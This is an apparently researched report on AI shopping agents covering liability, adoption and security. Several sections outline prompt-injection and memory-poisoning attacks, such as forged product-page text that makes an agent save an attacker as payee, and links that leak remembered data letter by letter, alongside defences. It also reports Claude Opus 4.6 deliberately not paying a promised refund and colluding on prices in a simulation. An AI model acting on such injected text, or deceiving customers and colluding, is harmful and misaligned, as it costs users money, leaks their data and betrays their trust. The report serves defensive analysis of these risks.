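*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) suggests that developers already have enough reason to prevent errors, since shops and banks can refuse agents that cause too many returns or chargebacks. This pressure works only if shops and banks can identify the agent. It is also weak against mistakes that users pay for without complaint, such as a slightly overpriced cartridge.

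Shops could bear the loss, since they control their product descriptions, can check a basket against a mandate, and already handle returns. But a shop that delivers exactly what an agent ordered has done nothing wrong, and making it pay would encourage it to block agents. Disputes also count toward limits that the card networks enforce. In Chargeflow's invented example, a shop has a dispute rate of 0.6 percent on ordinary orders. If agents placed a fifth of its orders and buyers disputed 6 percent of those, its overall rate would rise to 1.68 percent, above Visa's 1.5 percent threshold for large merchants.

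The argument for making banks pay is that they can spot unusual payments and absorb losses. Offering this protection might also attract customers. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* reports a survey in which half of consumers said fraud protections would make them trust agent shopping more. Banks can fairly reply that they see a $54 payment to an ink shop, not which cartridge the manager wanted. This objection will be weaker if shared records of customers' instructions, such as those in EMVCo's draft framework, come into use.

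Dividing losses by cause seems fairest. The agent company would pay for misreadings and hijackings, the shop for false descriptions, and the user for orders that matched a mistaken request. But investigating the cause of a $54 loss could easily cost more than $54. Automatic cover like that of American Express makes more sense for small purchases, with detailed investigations kept for larger ones.

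## The risks of combining memory, browsing and payment

Memory, browsing and payment each change the risks of the other two. Browsing exposes memory to text written by strangers. Memory means that a hostile page can cause a wrong order months after the agent read it, and it also gives attackers information to steal through other pages, such as an office address. Payment lets an attacker profit without persuading a person. Memory can also reduce risk, because an agent that remembers the shop its user normally buys from needs to visit fewer unfamiliar pages.

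### From a product page to next month's order

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this kind of attack in a simulated shop. A product page for a computer monitor ended with a forged customer question and a reply, supposedly from the shop, which said that its payment address had changed and asked the agent to save the new one for future orders. An agent running on the model Qwen3-235B did so. In a new session, the user asked for one more small item, and the agent ordered a keyboard with the attacker as the payee, without reopening the monitor's page. With GPT-5.4, the agent saved nothing and relied on the official checkout details on another product's page.

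The ink agent could fail in a similar way if it compares prices in November and finds false information on one page that the office's usual shop now sells through a different seller.

| What happens | Check that could stop it | Who runs the check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the false claim | A list of permitted sites, or a classifier that screens pages | The company that provides the agent |
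| The agent saves the new seller as the office's supplier | A rule that only the manager can change the supplier | The developer of the memory system |
| In December, the agent retrieves the claim | A label that prevents the agent from acting on unconfirmed claims | The developer of the harness |
| The agent fills a basket at the new seller for $58 | A comparison with a list of shops kept outside the agent's memory | The harness |
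| The agent asks to pay | A mandate or payment token that names the permitted shop | The wallet company or card network |
| The ink is poor, or never arrives | A look at the receipt, then a chargeback | The manager and the office's bank |

The $60 limit does not stop the order, because the order is below the limit. The shop's check of the mandate does not stop it either, because the attacker owns the shop.

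*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a similar sequence at a company help desk and argues that a check at any step would stop it. A check would work only if it didn't rely on the poisoned memory, so the agent should not draft the mandate's list of permitted shops from its own notes.

The agent is unlikely to correct the mistake by itself. Xu and colleagues tried 36 attacks through memory on each of five models, and the success rate ranged from 8 percent for GPT-5.4 to 53 percent for Qwen3-235B. Four of the models acted on more than three-quarters of the false notes they had saved, in at least one of five later sessions, and the rate did not fall steadily from one session to the next. In a separate test, three of the models had explicit permission to edit suspicious notes but never corrected or deleted one. Xu and colleagues repeated the same related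 request in every later session. The ink agent's work is similarly repetitive, but an agent with more varied work would probably act on the notes less often.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three things in one agent: it can read private data, it takes in text that strangers may have written, and it can pass information to the outside world. An attacker who hijacks such an agent can make it find and send out private information. Willison advises users to avoid the combination altogether rather than rely on filters, because a filter that stops 95 percent of attacks still lets a persistent attacker through.

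The ink agent has all three. It knows the office's address and past orders, it reads reviews, and it can type into forms. The office could remove any one of them:

- **Private data.** The agent could search in a fresh browser with no memory or logins. The manager would then have to supply the address and pay.
- **Untrusted content.** The agent could order a fixed product number through a shop's structured interface. It could no longer compare prices across the web or use shops that have only a website.
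- **Outward communication.** The harness could let the agent contact only the ink shop. The agent could still order, but a hostile review there might make it post the office's address in a review of its own.

Willison thinks outward communication is the easiest of the three to restrict. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began releasing widely in June 2026, restricts it by limiting network requests that could carry data to an attacker. The mode makes ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI's security chief recommends it mainly for people at higher risk.

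The trifecta describes data theft, so avoiding the trifecta does not prevent a bad purchase. An agent that has no information about the office except its printer model could still waste a $60 prepaid card after reading a false review.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers purchases as well. It says that in any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

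- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes something outside itself or communicates externally.

An agent that needs memory, browsing and payment should not work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them. In Meta's example, a travel assistant can search the web and use private information, but has to ask before it makes a reservation or pays a deposit.

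The ink agent can most easily obey the rule by filling the basket and waiting for the manager's approval. This takes the manager perhaps a minute a month, but the agent can't place orders while the manager is unavailable. The same rule would be impractical for an agent that buys hundreds of price queries at 2 cents each, unless software could validate the payments.

Memory creates a gap in the rule because Meta treats a new session with a fresh context window as a clean start. Suppose the agent browses without a wallet in November, then places an order in December through one trusted interface without reading other websites. Each session seems to have only two of the properties, but the false note from November is in the December session's context window. To close the gap, the harness has to treat notes that came from web pages as untrusted input in every later session.

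Meta says its rule does not protect against ordinary mistakes, and that a design that follows it can still fail if a user confirms an action without checking it.

Better models and automatic checks may make such rules less necessary. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. An Anthropic employee suggested that the company's article about the results could have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison asked for more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop an attack disguised as a normal step in installing software. The test also had only 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The results give an office some reason to let an agent spend $60 unsupervised, but much less to connect it to the company's bank account.

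### How repeated exposure adds up

Suppose each hostile page has a 0.5 percent chance of hijacking the agent, which is close to Claude Sonnet 5's rate without safeguards in Anthropic's browser tests. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* hostile pages succeeds is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, or about 10 percent for 20 pages and about 63 percent for 200.

Only hostile pages count toward these totals, and an agent that visits one familiar shop may read very few of them. The attempts also may not be independent. If 20 pages contain copies of the same attack, a model that resists the first copy will probably resist the others.

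Memory lets the risk from hostile pages build up over time. Suppose the agent reads 20 hostile pages and places one order each month. Without memory, each order has about a 10 percent chance of being affected by that month's pages. If every successful attack left a false note that the agent later followed, the tenth order would be exposed to all 200 pages and have a 63 percent chance of being affected. The actual figure would be lower, because agents don't save or retrieve every false note.

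### What a spending cap does not protect

If the wallet company enforces a $60 monthly cap, the office can lose at most $60 a month, or $720 a year if nobody notices. More hostile pages make a loss more likely but can't raise that maximum.

Data leaks can't be capped the way spending can. One message can contain everything the agent can read, and the disclosure can't be reversed the way a payment can be refunded. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes this distinction between data and money, and advises companies to limit what an agent can read as well as what it can send.

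Two attacks on Claude show how remembered information can leak. In July 2026, Willison described one by Ayush Paul. Paul built a website that told Claude to find the user's profile by following links letter by letter. The links Claude opened spelled out private details from its memory, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had tried to prevent such leaks by restricting which addresses Claude could open, but it still allowed links on pages Claude had already visited. Anthropic has since removed that exception.

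Johann Rehberger published the other attack, *Claude Pirate*, on Embrace The Red in 2025. It used hidden instructions to make Claude copy a past conversation into a file and upload the file to the attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic first rejected the report as a model safety issue, then accepted it as a security vulnerability. In both attacks, the data left through a route Claude was allowed to use, so a list of permitted sites protects data only if an attacker can't receive messages through any of them.

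A payment can also be within the cap but exceed the agent's authority. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that renews a software subscription because it needs the software to finish its work. The supplier and the amount may be permitted, but nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. The ink agent could make the same mistake by accepting a $55 monthly ink plan that commits the office for a year.

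### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Against a false seller within the limit | Against a leaked address | Cost to the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents for reading and paying | Works if the paying agent ignores unconfirmed claims | Works if the reading agent has no private data | More setup, and slower changes of supplier |
| Least privilege, meaning only the access a task needs | Works if the payment token names one shop | Reduces what can leak | New permissions for each kind of task |
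| Spending cap | Limits the loss | None | Larger orders need a new limit |
| Approval by the user | Works if the manager notices the seller | Works only if the leak requires approval | Time and attention |
| Logs and reversal | May recover the money | Can reveal the leak but not undo it | Time to investigate |

Separating the agent that reads from the agent that pays only partly protects against attacks if the reading agent can pass on a false claim. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting false claims in emails, chat messages, forum posts and marketplace listings, then giving the agent a new task in a later session. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and no defence, the attacks succeeded in 97 of 120 trials. With a simple split between a reader and an actor, 60 still succeeded, because the reader's summary could contain the false claim.

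Their own design, ZoneClaw, also divides the memory. Claims from outside go into an untrusted zone that the acting agent can't read. A separate gatekeeper moves a claim into trusted memory only if existing trusted information supports it. None of the 120 attacks succeeded against this design. Across four models, it reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agents still completed 458 of the tasks.

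In a smaller test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 34 of 60 attacks succeeded when the gatekeeper was removed but the zones were kept. Ma and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence, but ZoneClaw also resisted 30 attacks written with knowledge of how it works. With such a system, the ink agent could remember a new seller's offer but would not buy from that seller until the manager confirmed it. If the usual shop really did close, the manager would have to tell the agent.

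Logs are most useful when they link a payment to the memory that prompted it and to the web page that memory came from. The user can then delete the right note as well as return an unwanted purchase. Stopping the agent may not prevent further charges, because a payment token it has already issued to a shop can remain valid until someone cancels it.

### Whether people read approval requests

Most evidence about how users respond to permission requests comes from programming agents, which ask far more often than an agent that buys ink would. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from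 about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an earlier independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that auto mode missed significantly more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported.

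Other studies suggest that people struggle with frequent requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7 percent of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not make the command's effects clear.

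People seem to pay more attention to less routine questions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, though many of them may simply want something different rather than have noticed a danger. One request a month that shows the shop, the cartridge and the total should therefore work much better than dozens a day. It would work better still if it included a warning to the manager that the office had never bought from this seller.

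Checking a purchase carefully before approving it does not protect the user if the screen is wrong. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, used ordinary product descriptions to manipulate shopping agents that pay through AP2. In 56 percent of attempts, the agent built a validly signed basket that differed from what the user had been shown. Another attack made the agent fetch a different user's payment details 90 percent of the time. These rates are for the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default, but the weakness also appeared in other models and in Google's consumer assistant. Louck and colleagues propose that software tie each item in the basket to the listing the user saw, and each request for payment details to the session that made it.

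## How these agents are used, and how well they buy and sell

Millions of people now have an agent that can remember what they want, use websites and pay. The two most prominent are OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. Most published figures about them are counts of accounts and visits, which are weak evidence of how many orders the agents complete, or complete correctly.

### Dots and Muse

OpenAI introduced its Dots agents in September 2026. Each Dot had its own cloud computer and ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened the agents to a cheaper subscription, citing improved efficiency (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). That subscription, the Plus plan, costs $20 a month (Bonifacic, *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, 2026).

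OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a television its user bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This example needs all of a Dot's abilities, since the agent has to remember the purchase, keep watching the price and read the shop's rules without a new request from the user.

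Payments came later, on 13 November, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for adults in the United States with the more expensive Pro plan. Someone with a Dot may therefore not have the wallet. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026), the user approves each purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network then issues a payment token with its own card number, expiry date and security code, so shops can accept it with their existing systems.

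The office manager could use this for the monthly ink order, but would have to approve each order. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods. The manager could then, for example, give the agent standing permission to spend $60 a month on ink.

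Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada on 8 September. It is free for most uses, and users can connect it to their email and calendars. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Muse can browse the web, send emails and book travel, and that Meta worked with Stripe from the start so that Muse could make payments.

Users can give Muse permission that lasts beyond a single request, and they may misjudge what it covers. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) describes a seller in Toronto, Matt Robb, who let Muse answer messages on Facebook Marketplace without asking each time. Under that permission, Muse also made an appointment for a buyer to collect a keyboard. Robb had expected Muse to ask him again before a stranger came to the building. A Meta executive said the company's review found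 no breach of privacy controls, which may be true but doesn't address Robb's complaint.

Claude and Gemini also have memory and can operate a browser. A browser agent can buy things without its own wallet by using a card that the shop has already saved.

### Accounts, daily use and purchases

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Other counts are much lower because many people try an app only once.

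| What the figure counts | Number of people | Date in 2026 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up Muse | More than 10 million | 21 October | Meta |
| Used Muse in some way during a week | More than 4 million | About 1 October | Meta's internal data |
| Gave Muse at least one prompt during a week | More than 3 million | About 1 October | Meta's internal data |
| Used Muse on one day | 2.5 million | 16 October | Estimate by Sensor Tower |

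The weekly figures come from The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, and EconoTimes reports the estimate from Sensor Tower, which measures app use. The daily estimate matches a statement by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, which Hutchinson (2026) quotes in *Meta says shopping is Muse’s primary use case*. Zuckerberg said about 25 percent of people who had set up Muse used it "on any given day". Some news reports turned this into a quarter of users using Muse daily, which is a different claim because the 2.5 million people who use it one day may not be the same people who use it the next.

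Sensor Tower estimated that 30 percent of American users returned to Muse seven days after installing it, compared with an average of 19 percent for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. After 14 days the figures were 23 and 16 percent. Muse therefore seems to retain users better than older AI apps, although most still leave within a week. Sensor Tower also estimated that Meta devoted 39 percent of its own advertising spending to Muse in the first weeks of October, so the number of accounts partly reflects the size of that campaign.

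Shopping is the most common use, according to Zuckerberg, and the average purchase is over $200. Most purchases could be much smaller than that, since nine $50 orders and one $1,550 flight average $200.

The number of people who have bought something is less clear. According to the Thai news site PostToday (2026), more than one in four users shop with Muse. The Ukrainian report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) applies the same fraction to "engaged" users, a narrower group that it doesn't define. If the engaged users were the 4 million who opened Muse in a week, about a million people would have bought something, and one average order each would total about $200 million. If the fraction applied to everyone with an account, there would be about 2.5 million buyers. Neither figure measures how many orders were wrong or returned.

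Fear of losing money probably keeps some people from letting agents buy things for them, judging by the consumer survey Worldpay reported. But what people say they would trust poorly predicts what they will do when an app offers to buy their groceries.

### What became of Instant Checkout

OpenAI's first attempt at selling inside ChatGPT, Instant Checkout, lasted about six months. It launched in September 2025 with American sellers on Etsy, and OpenAI planned to add more than a million Shopify merchants (Fortune, 2025). Shoppers who asked ChatGPT for a product could buy it without leaving the conversation. Instant Checkout used the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

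Walmart joined in November 2025 and offered about 200,000 products, according to Search Engine Land's *Walmart*. Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of the project, said the conversion rate (the share of shoppers who go on to buy) was one-third as high for products sold inside ChatGPT as for products that sent shoppers to Walmart's website.

The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because the two groups of products were different and shoppers who click through to a website may already be more determined to buy. But Briefly's *Why Walmart and OpenAI Are Shaking Up Their Agentic Shopping Deal* also quotes Danker's explanation that Instant Checkout made people buy items one at a time, and they feared "that they're going to receive five boxes" instead of one.

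Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) lists other problems on the merchants' side: connecting each merchant, keeping product data accurate and supporting loyalty schemes. The trade blog EcomCrew, in *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout*, says that only about 12 Shopify merchants ever went live and that OpenAI never built a system for collecting state sales taxes.

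In March 2026 OpenAI said that the first version had not been flexible enough. The company said it would let merchants use their own checkouts and focus on helping people find products. According to Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026), Etsy began building its own app inside ChatGPT and expected the app to give it more control. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) concluded that AI was mostly affecting what people decided to buy rather than where they paid.

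Instant Checkout, the earlier design, brought each shop's products and orders into ChatGPT, so every shop had to do some work before it could sell anything there. With ChatGPT Wallet, the agent goes to the shop's existing website and pays with what looks like an ordinary card. The shop keeps its basket, delivery options and returns policy. This removes the one-item problem, but the purchase now depends on whether the agent can operate the website and whether the website allows agents.

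### What sways a shopping agent

An agent that reaches the checkout may still have chosen badly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how models choose between similar products. They built a mock online shop and asked agents running on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to pick one item from a page of listings. They randomly changed the order of the listings and their prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because these changes were random, they had to be the cause of any consistent difference in what the agents bought.

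A product's position on the page strongly affected whether the models chose it, although position doesn't indicate quality. All the models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns, so a seller can't buy one position that is best for every agent. The models were less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. They favoured lower prices and higher ratings, but some did so much more strongly than others, so two customers with the same request could get different products just because they used different agents.

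The team also gave a seller its own agent, which rewrote product descriptions to appeal to the buyers' models. Small changes to a description could substantially raise a product's market share. These changes worked without hidden commands, so a prompt-injection filter would have nothing to detect.

Most of this is avoidable when the agent is buying ink, because ordinary code in the harness can discard listings for the wrong cartridge and sort the rest by total price, including delivery. The model's preferences matter more when the request is vague, such as "a good office chair", because no simple rule can replace its judgment. A user could ask the agent to choose several times, with the listings in a different order each time. If the answer changes, that is a sign that the choice is close to arbitrary.

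The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to position. Newer models still got most of the linked purchases wrong in the Tampere study, but those purchases had to meet strict compatibility rules, which made the test harder than picking one product from a page.

Companies that provide agents may also have reasons to prefer one seller over another. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, and Osmonbekov points out that this gives Meta influence over which sellers people discover. If one ink shop pays the fee and a cheaper one doesn't, Meta earns more when the agent picks the more expensive shop. OpenAI currently takes no cut of Wallet purchases.

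### Agents that trade with other agents

Businesses can have agents too. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with agents for businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. A typical experiment had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, messaged them, received proposals and paid for one. The researchers knew what every customer wanted and how much it was worth to them, so they could calculate how good each deal was.

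The best models came close to the ideal result only when the search returned a short list of good matches. With longer lists their results got worse, mostly because the agents contacted few of the businesses they had found. They also tended to accept the first proposal that met the request. In these tests, answering quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as great as offering better value. An office using such an agent might pay $59 to the first ink shop that replied when another was about to offer the same cartridges for $48.

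Prompt injection redirected all the payments of GPT-4o and two smaller open models to the dishonest business, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the test. These models also date from 2025, and the attack rates in Anthropic's later tests show how much resistance can vary between models. The harness can easily counter the habit of taking the first offer, with any model, by collecting proposals until a deadline and only then passing them on.

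This research may soon matter more. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, expects agents to stop navigating websites "like a human" and deal directly with businesses' agents. If she is right, a shop could adjust its offers to each customer's agent, and a customer whose agent bargained badly might never learn that others paid less.

### Claude as a shopkeeper

In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs tested how well Claude Sonnet 3.7 could sell by having it run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claude chose products, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers over Slack. People restocked the shelves.

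The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claude turned down an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Avoiding these mistakes did not require difficult calculations. Claude knew how to work out a profit margin, but it often gave in to friendly requests.

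In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) ran the business, and shops opened in New York and London. The team gave the agent better records of stock and costs, a browser, and a procedure requiring it to check prices and delivery times before quoting a price. Losing weeks became rare, and Anthropic gave much of the credit to the procedures. A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was supposed to control spending. It helped much less, and approved requests for lenient treatment far more often than it refused them.

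Customers could still talk the shopkeeper into bad decisions. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, and the agents were willing until somebody pointed out that American law has banned onion futures trading since 1958. Joanna Stern and colleagues tried a version of the system at *The Wall Street Journal*, where journalists persuaded it to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. The journalists were trying to break it, as Anthropic's employees often were, so an ordinary shop would probably lose less.

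Newer models are better at making money, at least in simulation. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished with about $8,000 on average, ahead of about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. But it also promised a customer a refund and deliberately didn't pay it, and in a version with competing machines it agreed with its rivals to keep prices up. The first Claude shopkeeper was too generous to its customers, but a more profitable one may treat them worse, so profit alone is a bad measure of whether a business can leave an agent in charge.

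### Agents inside companies

Companies mostly use agents for narrower work than running a shop. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build or run agents and studied 20 deployments in detail. Among the deployed agents, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. In 74 percent of cases, the developers relied mainly on people to judge the results. Respondents named reliability as their greatest difficulty. The typical business agent therefore worked under supervision rather than as an independent buyer, though models have improved a good deal since then and companies may now allow longer runs.

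Savings are harder to establish because most published figures, including the Rakuten results, come from companies that sell agents or from customers those companies chose. One of the best independent studies, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), measured a simpler tool. It followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The workers resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most. The workers decided which suggestions to send, so the study doesn't show what a company would save if an agent answered customers by itself. Time spent checking an agent's work also reduces the saving. If an agent saves an employee ten minutes on a purchase order and checking it takes eight, the company saves two minutes of work and still has to pay for the agent.

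OpenAI now turns Dots on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise. This gives many employees access to the agents, but it is little evidence of how many use them or whether employers let the agents spend money.

### The dispute over what limits these agents

Companies that build agents tend to see missing infrastructure as the main obstacle. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that websites may block agents unintentionally, and that payment systems will have to recognise agents' legitimate purchases. Constantin reports that fraud checks can also cause orders to be declined or cancelled, and that OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention and payment companies to make this less common. Amazon, however, deliberately keeps outside agents from buying in its shop, and in November United Airlines announced that it would stop them from booking tickets.

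The best evidence for this view is how fast people began to shop with Muse. Stripe had to raise its credit limits in the first week because, Zuckerberg said, volumes were "above what any of us expected", which suggests that people do want agents to buy things. Instant Checkout also partly fits the explanation, since shoppers could not fill a basket and few merchants were connected.

Sceptics can point to the same history, in which the infrastructure came first and few customers followed. Walmart had 200,000 products in Instant Checkout and a working way to pay, but shoppers still preferred its website. Agents that pay by x402 have had working wallets and thousands of listed services, yet Ling and colleagues could trace only about $670 a day to those services. Steele adds that OpenAI has to win over people who have heard many stories about AI making things up and security breaches by OpenAI's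 own models.

Shops block agents partly because they expect fraud and mistakes, and OpenAI asks for a fingerprint before every purchase partly to protect users from the same things. More reliable agents would make both precautions less necessary. But better models alone can't get a company like Amazon to stop blocking agents, because it also has advertising revenue to protect.

Cost is another limit, though neither side emphasises it much. Osmonbekov describes Muse as expensive to run, and Сизов reports that Meta hopes to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient. A percentage fee on a $200 purchase might cover the computing, but the same fee on a $54 ink order would bring in about a quarter as much, and the agent may need just as many steps to place it.

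The evidence supports the infrastructure explanation more strongly for consumer shopping than for small payments between programs. Muse's early volumes are hard to reconcile with a general lack of demand, but the figures come from Meta, cover only six weeks, and followed a large advertising campaign. Shopify's decision to open its merchants' checkouts to browser agents in September provides a better test. Lack of access was the main obstacle if agents' orders at those shops rise quickly with few returns or disputes, but not if orders stay low while the checkouts remain open.
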